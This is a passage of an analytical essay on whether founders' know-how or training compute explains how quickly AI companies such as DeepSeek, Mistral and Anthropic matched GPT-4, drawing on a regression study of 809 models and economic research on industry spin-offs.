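| Model close to GPT-4 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | Grok-2, August 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
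| Months after founding | 24 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Months after GPT-4 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| MMLU score | 85.5% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 1 × 10^25 | About 2 × 10^25 | About 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The companies reported the MMLU scores themselves, and GPT-4's was 86.4%. DeepSeek's compute follows from figures it published. Inflection said it used 40% as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The compute figures for Mistral and xAI are rough outside estimates.

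Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with the DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's three founders, was a lead author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, and the other two had worked on Meta's Llama models. Elon Musk recruited xAI's founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere.

Their reputations also helped them raise money. Within two months of its founding, before it had a product, Mistral raised about $113 million, close to what Anthropic raised in its first round.

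Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a 2024 interview, he said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous major model, had come back from overseas. He described the staff as mostly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral interns and people a few years out of university. But High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 GPUs in 2021, so DeepSeek had engineers who knew how to run one.

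Measured from founding, DeepSeek was as fast as xAI and only two months slower than Mistral. It also used about a ninth of xAI's compute, partly because DeepSeek-V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and so takes far less compute to train than an ordinary model of the same size. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, came out a month later. In *MedHELM* (2025), which tested models on 35 medical benchmarks, R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-4o won 57%.

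By date, DeepSeek was the last of the four companies, nine months after Inflection and about nine months after Anthropic. This may reflect when the companies started, since Inflection was the oldest and DeepSeek the youngest. Even if background made no difference, DeepSeek, the only one without veterans, would have had a one-in-four chance of finishing last.

Anthropic took about three years from its founding to produce Claude 3 Opus, but that overstates how slow it was, because for the first two years there was no GPT-4 to match and Anthropic could not have afforded to train such a model. A company that started in 2023 had GPT-4 as a target, and investors knew that such a model was possible.

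DeepSeek's record is therefore good evidence that a team could do without veterans by 2024, provided it had talented people, plenty of chips and a patient owner. It is much weaker evidence about 2021. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, its engineers could read DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws, Meta's logbook and detailed papers on the Llama models. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) described how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained models on more than 10,000 chips. Anthropic had almost none of this material when it started, and the free training software available then was less advanced.

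Newcomers could also train their models on the outputs of existing ones, a method called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this on a large scale, it got some of the benefit of OpenAI's know-how without hiring anyone who had it.

The comparison also leaves out companies that failed. David Luan, whom Brown and colleagues thanked for early support in scaling up GPT-3, co-founded Adept in 2022 with two inventors of the transformer. Adept raised over $400 million but never released a model that matched GPT-4, and in 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of the team. Even Inflection was hardly a lasting success, since Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff less than two weeks after Inflection-2.5 came out. Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had no such veterans, raised hundreds of millions of dollars and then largely stopped competing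 with the biggest models.

Nobody seems to have counted how many companies with and without veterans tried to match GPT-4. If ten with veterans and a hundred without them had tried, three successes in the first group and one in the second would mean success rates of 30% and 1%, and experience would look decisive. But if only three companies without veterans had tried, their rate would be 33%, and experience would seem not to help.

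## How much of model performance know-how explains

Companies differ in so many ways at once that comparing a handful of them can't settle how much know-how matters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) took a statistical approach instead. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and tested whether some developers consistently get better scores than others from the same training compute.

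### How the regression works

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Mertens and colleagues adjusted them so that random guessing counts as zero, then converted each one to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Equal steps in log-odds therefore mean smaller and smaller gains in the score as it approaches 100%. They then fitted this formula:

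log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

C is training compute. The period effect covers progress that all developers share, and takes one of three values depending on when the model came out. The developer effect is the same for all of a company's models, and is estimated separately for each of ten major developers, relative to a group of small ones. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

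Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that would have scored 50% (odds of 1 to 1) now has odds of 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69%. A developer that is ten times as efficient gets the same improvement without any extra compute. The general rule is

efficiency factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

### What the study found

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%. Splitting these models into large and small ones raised the share for developer effects to as high as 34%, probably because compute explains less of the variation among models of similar size.

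Models from the same company also varied widely in how efficiently they turned compute into test scores. After controlling for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Knowing who made a model therefore helps little in predicting its efficiency.

The study's best-known result is about the frontier, meaning the highest-scoring models of each period. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the change of developer added 0.3. But GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model with its compute, and Llama 2 scored higher than it predicts for a Meta model, which together subtracted 1.3. The actual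 rise was 2.5, less than the growth in compute alone would have produced.

Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share of frontier performance as 80–90%. The exact shares are 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5, and they depend on the baseline chosen for compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/300,000 of GPT-3's training compute. That baseline is reasonable for a history of the whole field, but Anthropic's founders had worked at GPT-3's scale before they started the company.

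### Anthropic's own estimate

The appendix gives an effect for each major developer. Seven of the ten are:

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Efficiency factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

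At face value, the estimate means that a small developer would have needed 8.7 times as much compute as Anthropic to get the same performance. The compute used to train Anthropic's largest model doubled about every four months between December 2021 and March 2024, so an advantage of that size would have equalled about a year of that growth.

It also changes the share attributed to compute. Claude 3 Opus can be compared with a hypothetical model that a small developer trained a year earlier, in early 2023, with GPT-3's compute. With Epoch AI's estimate of Opus's compute, the formula attributes 1.35 of the difference in log-odds to extra compute, 0.70 to shared progress and 0.74 to Anthropic's developer effect. Compute then accounts for 48% of the predicted difference. If the baseline is 10^18 FLOP instead of GPT-3's compute, the same coefficients attribute 80% to compute.

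But the estimate of 8.7 is extremely uncertain. A standard 95% range for Anthropic's effect runs from −0.56 to 2.04, which corresponds to efficiency factors from about 0.2 to 380. The data are compatible with Anthropic being much better than a small developer, or somewhat worse.

Much of this uncertainty is about how much extra compute improves performance. Anthropic's models are far larger than those of the small developers, so the formula has to extrapolate how well a small developer would have done with far more compute. If extra compute helps a little less than the formula assumes, Anthropic's skill must explain more of its models' scores.

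The data also appear to include no more than three Anthropic models. The researchers normally required more than three before giving a developer its own effect, but made an exception for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI because their models were well known and scored highly. If efficiency varies as much within Anthropic as within major developers generally, an average over three models would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much smaller, a factor of 1.2.

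The study therefore gives no sign that Anthropic was better or worse than OpenAI at turning compute into test scores. One would expect this if Anthropic's founders had taken OpenAI's methods with them, but it would also happen if both companies had learned most of what mattered after the split.

### The compute figures

The researchers often had to rely on outside guesses about the size of closed models. They took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, an online list that puts GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 175 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published either model's size.

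Some of these guesses may be circular. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles the list, based his estimate for xAI's Grok-3 partly on its benchmark performance. If a model's score helps determine its estimated size, a regression of scores on size will tend to make compute look more important than it is. The guesses can also be far off. The public list puts Grok-3 at 928 billion parameters, but Elon Musk later said it was based on a model with 3 trillion, the figure in the Pro version of Thompson's list. An error of that size in the compute figure would shift a model's estimated effect by 0.4, more than half of Anthropic's developer effect.

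Mertens and colleagues knew that these figures were weak, so they repeated the analysis without them and reported that compute still dominated. In that analysis, DeepSeek-V3 becomes the top model at the end of the period, with a score of 73%. They put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the usual formula gives for all of the model's parameters, not just the small share it uses for each token. DeepSeek's own figures imply about 18 times less compute.

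The rise from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.8 in log-odds, and the study attributes 1.5 of it to compute. With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5, and most of the improvement would come from better methods, including DeepSeek's decision to use only a small part of the network at a time. These numbers are rough, because correcting every model with this error would also change the slope. The error probably also explains some of DeepSeek's low place in the table.

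The slope is also less steep for large models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. Random errors in the compute figures tend to flatten the slope, so the true slope may be steeper. Compute is still the largest single influence on measured performance, but its lead is much smaller than the 80–90% figure suggests.

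### Why a developer effect is not inherited know-how

The formula combines all the causes of Anthropic's developer effect into one number, so even a perfect estimate would not separately measure what its founders brought from OpenAI. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning methods, good datasets, teacher models and excellent engineering among the possible causes. By the period they studied, Anthropic had hired most of its staff from outside OpenAI and developed methods of its own, such as Constitutional AI.

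Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the study's examples of efficient training, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original's outputs. The study's compute figure for Minitron seems to cover only this imitation training, so Nvidia's apparent skill partly reflects compute it had already used on the larger model.

Other kinds of know-how don't appear in the developer effect. The study measures compute as the number of operations in the final run. Doubling utilisation gives a company twice as many operations from the same chips, but the regression counts this as more compute. The developer effect also leaves out skill at avoiding failed runs, which may save a team months.

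The regression is better suited to detecting experience with scaling laws, because dividing compute well between model size and training data improves a model without using more compute. Know-how in RLHF is harder to detect with MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. An assistant could become much more helpful and honest with little change in its score.

The data also begin only in October 2022, well after Anthropic had built its first training system and its 52-billion-parameter model. Each company's developer effect is fixed for the whole period, so it can't show whether an early advantage faded or explain improvement from one Claude model to the next.

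Finally, the chips that the founders' reputation helped pay for count as compute, not as know-how.

### Companies that former employees start

Nobody has counted the AI companies that tried to match GPT-4 and failed, which weakens the case comparisons. Economists have made such counts for older industries, where employees of leading companies often left to start competitors, which economists call spin-offs or spin-outs.

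Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied disk drive makers from 1977 to 1997, including those that went out of business. Of 153 entrants, 40 were spin-outs, with an average of two or three founders who had just left an existing manufacturer. The researchers measured a company's technical know-how by how much data its drives could store per square inch, relative to the best drive of the same diameter on the market.

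Spin-outs from technically strong parents tended to be technically stronger for as long as they existed. Other things being equal, a spin-out from a parent whose drives had 90% of the best density would be about 6 percentage points closer to the best than a spin-out from a parent at 50%. Spin-outs were also about 14 points closer to the best than start-ups whose founders came from outside the industry. They were more likely to survive than any other kind of entrant, even after adjusting for the quality of their drives.

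The difference was larger for getting new products to market early. A third of the spin-outs whose parents had been early with new disk sizes were early themselves, compared with 7% of the other spin-outs.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders pass on knowledge better than ordinary recruits do, because founders can change how a whole company works and have no reason to withhold what they know. This fits Anthropic, where people who had run GPT-3's training took charge of the new training system. But the study doesn't directly compare founders with equally experienced recruits.

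It also can't separate what the founders inherited from what they learned later. Good companies may simply hire people who would have built good disk drives wherever they had worked before.

The economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson raise similar doubts in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), which reviews studies of cars, lasers, disk drives and computer chips. They agree that better companies produce better spin-offs. Of the 13 spin-offs that made leading cars, 11 came from four early leaders of the industry: Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick. However, they point out that successful founders often pursued ideas their old employers had rejected, and they question what those founders had learned from their employers.

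Their own explanation is disagreement. In their mathematical model, a company's strategy is a weighted average of what its managers believe, and a manager leaves when

(manager's belief − company's strategy)² ≥ cost of starting a new company

Managers in Klepper and Thompson's model trust their own information more than their colleagues', so talking doesn't resolve their disagreements. Nine of the 13 leading car spin-offs followed disputes over what to build or how to run the company. The model predicts that spin-offs start with worse strategies than their parents on average, because one person's view is usually further from the truth than a group's. Klepper and Thompson admit that some of the model's predictions don't fit the data.

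Anthropic partly fits this pattern. Its founders left a leading company after a serious disagreement, and most had held senior jobs there. But the engineers behind the leading disk drive spin-offs left because their employers wouldn't sell the smaller drives they had worked on, whereas OpenAI had paid for GPT-3 and went on to train GPT-4. Anthropic's founders therefore had a smaller gap in the market to fill, and probably relied more on being able to do the same work as their old employer.

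Experience in a related industry can sometimes substitute for experience in the same one. Car spin-offs lasted longer than start-ups with no relevant background, but did about as well as entrants from related industries. In lasers, companies that came from industrial electronics survived about as long as spin-offs. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund with its own large GPU cluster, looks a bit like these entrants from related industries. But in disk drives, companies that moved in from other industries had worse technology than ordinary start-ups.

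The advantage may not extend to every kind of business. The study *Parental endowments versus business acumen* discusses a wave of failures among spin-offs in low-tech services. Even in high-tech industries, the research mostly measures how long companies last. It supports the idea that Anthropic's origins improved its chances, but it can't show how many months those origins saved on the way to Claude 3 Opus.

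### Know-how against compute

The case that know-how explains model performance is strongest for Anthropic's first year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, not on training the models they release. People who leave OpenAI remembering the results of its experiments therefore take with them knowledge that OpenAI used compute to get. Ben Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 imply that OpenAI spent about $37 million on compute beyond the final run. Repeating all that work on the newer A100 chips might have cost about $6 million, but it would also have taken time, and an inexperienced team would first have had to work out which experiments were worth running.

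According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can study what other laboratories have published.

The best reply is that Anthropic could have afforded to learn what its founders already knew. Six million dollars is about 5% of its first funding round, and AI21 Labs reached GPT-3's scale with less money and none of GPT-3's authors. Some of the founders' know-how was also wrong, including their rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. On this view, their experience made the first year cheaper and less risky, but a capable team of newcomers would have achieved similar results some months later.

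The argument for compute is strongest for the years after that. Anthropic's largest model in March 2024 used about 130 times as much compute as its largest in December 2021. To get the same improvement from skill alone, the company would have had to become about 130 times as efficient. That is more than twice the largest efficiency advantage over small developers that Mertens and colleagues found for any company.

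Epoch AI similarly doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying other laboratories' methods or training on the outputs of stronger models. The leaders can also invent and copy, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Training on a rival's outputs helps the companies with less compute more, and might make their compute several times as effective, but Epoch AI thinks this probably isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. It cautions that the evidence is limited and that a big breakthrough could change the answer.

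Someone who favours know-how can accept all of this and still reply that Anthropic got part of its compute because of the founders' earlier work. Chips are also much less useful to a company that can't keep a long training run going. By 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had used roughly equal compute for their best models, so Anthropic was no longer short of chips compared with OpenAI, but it still needed people who could use them to train a model as good as GPT-4.
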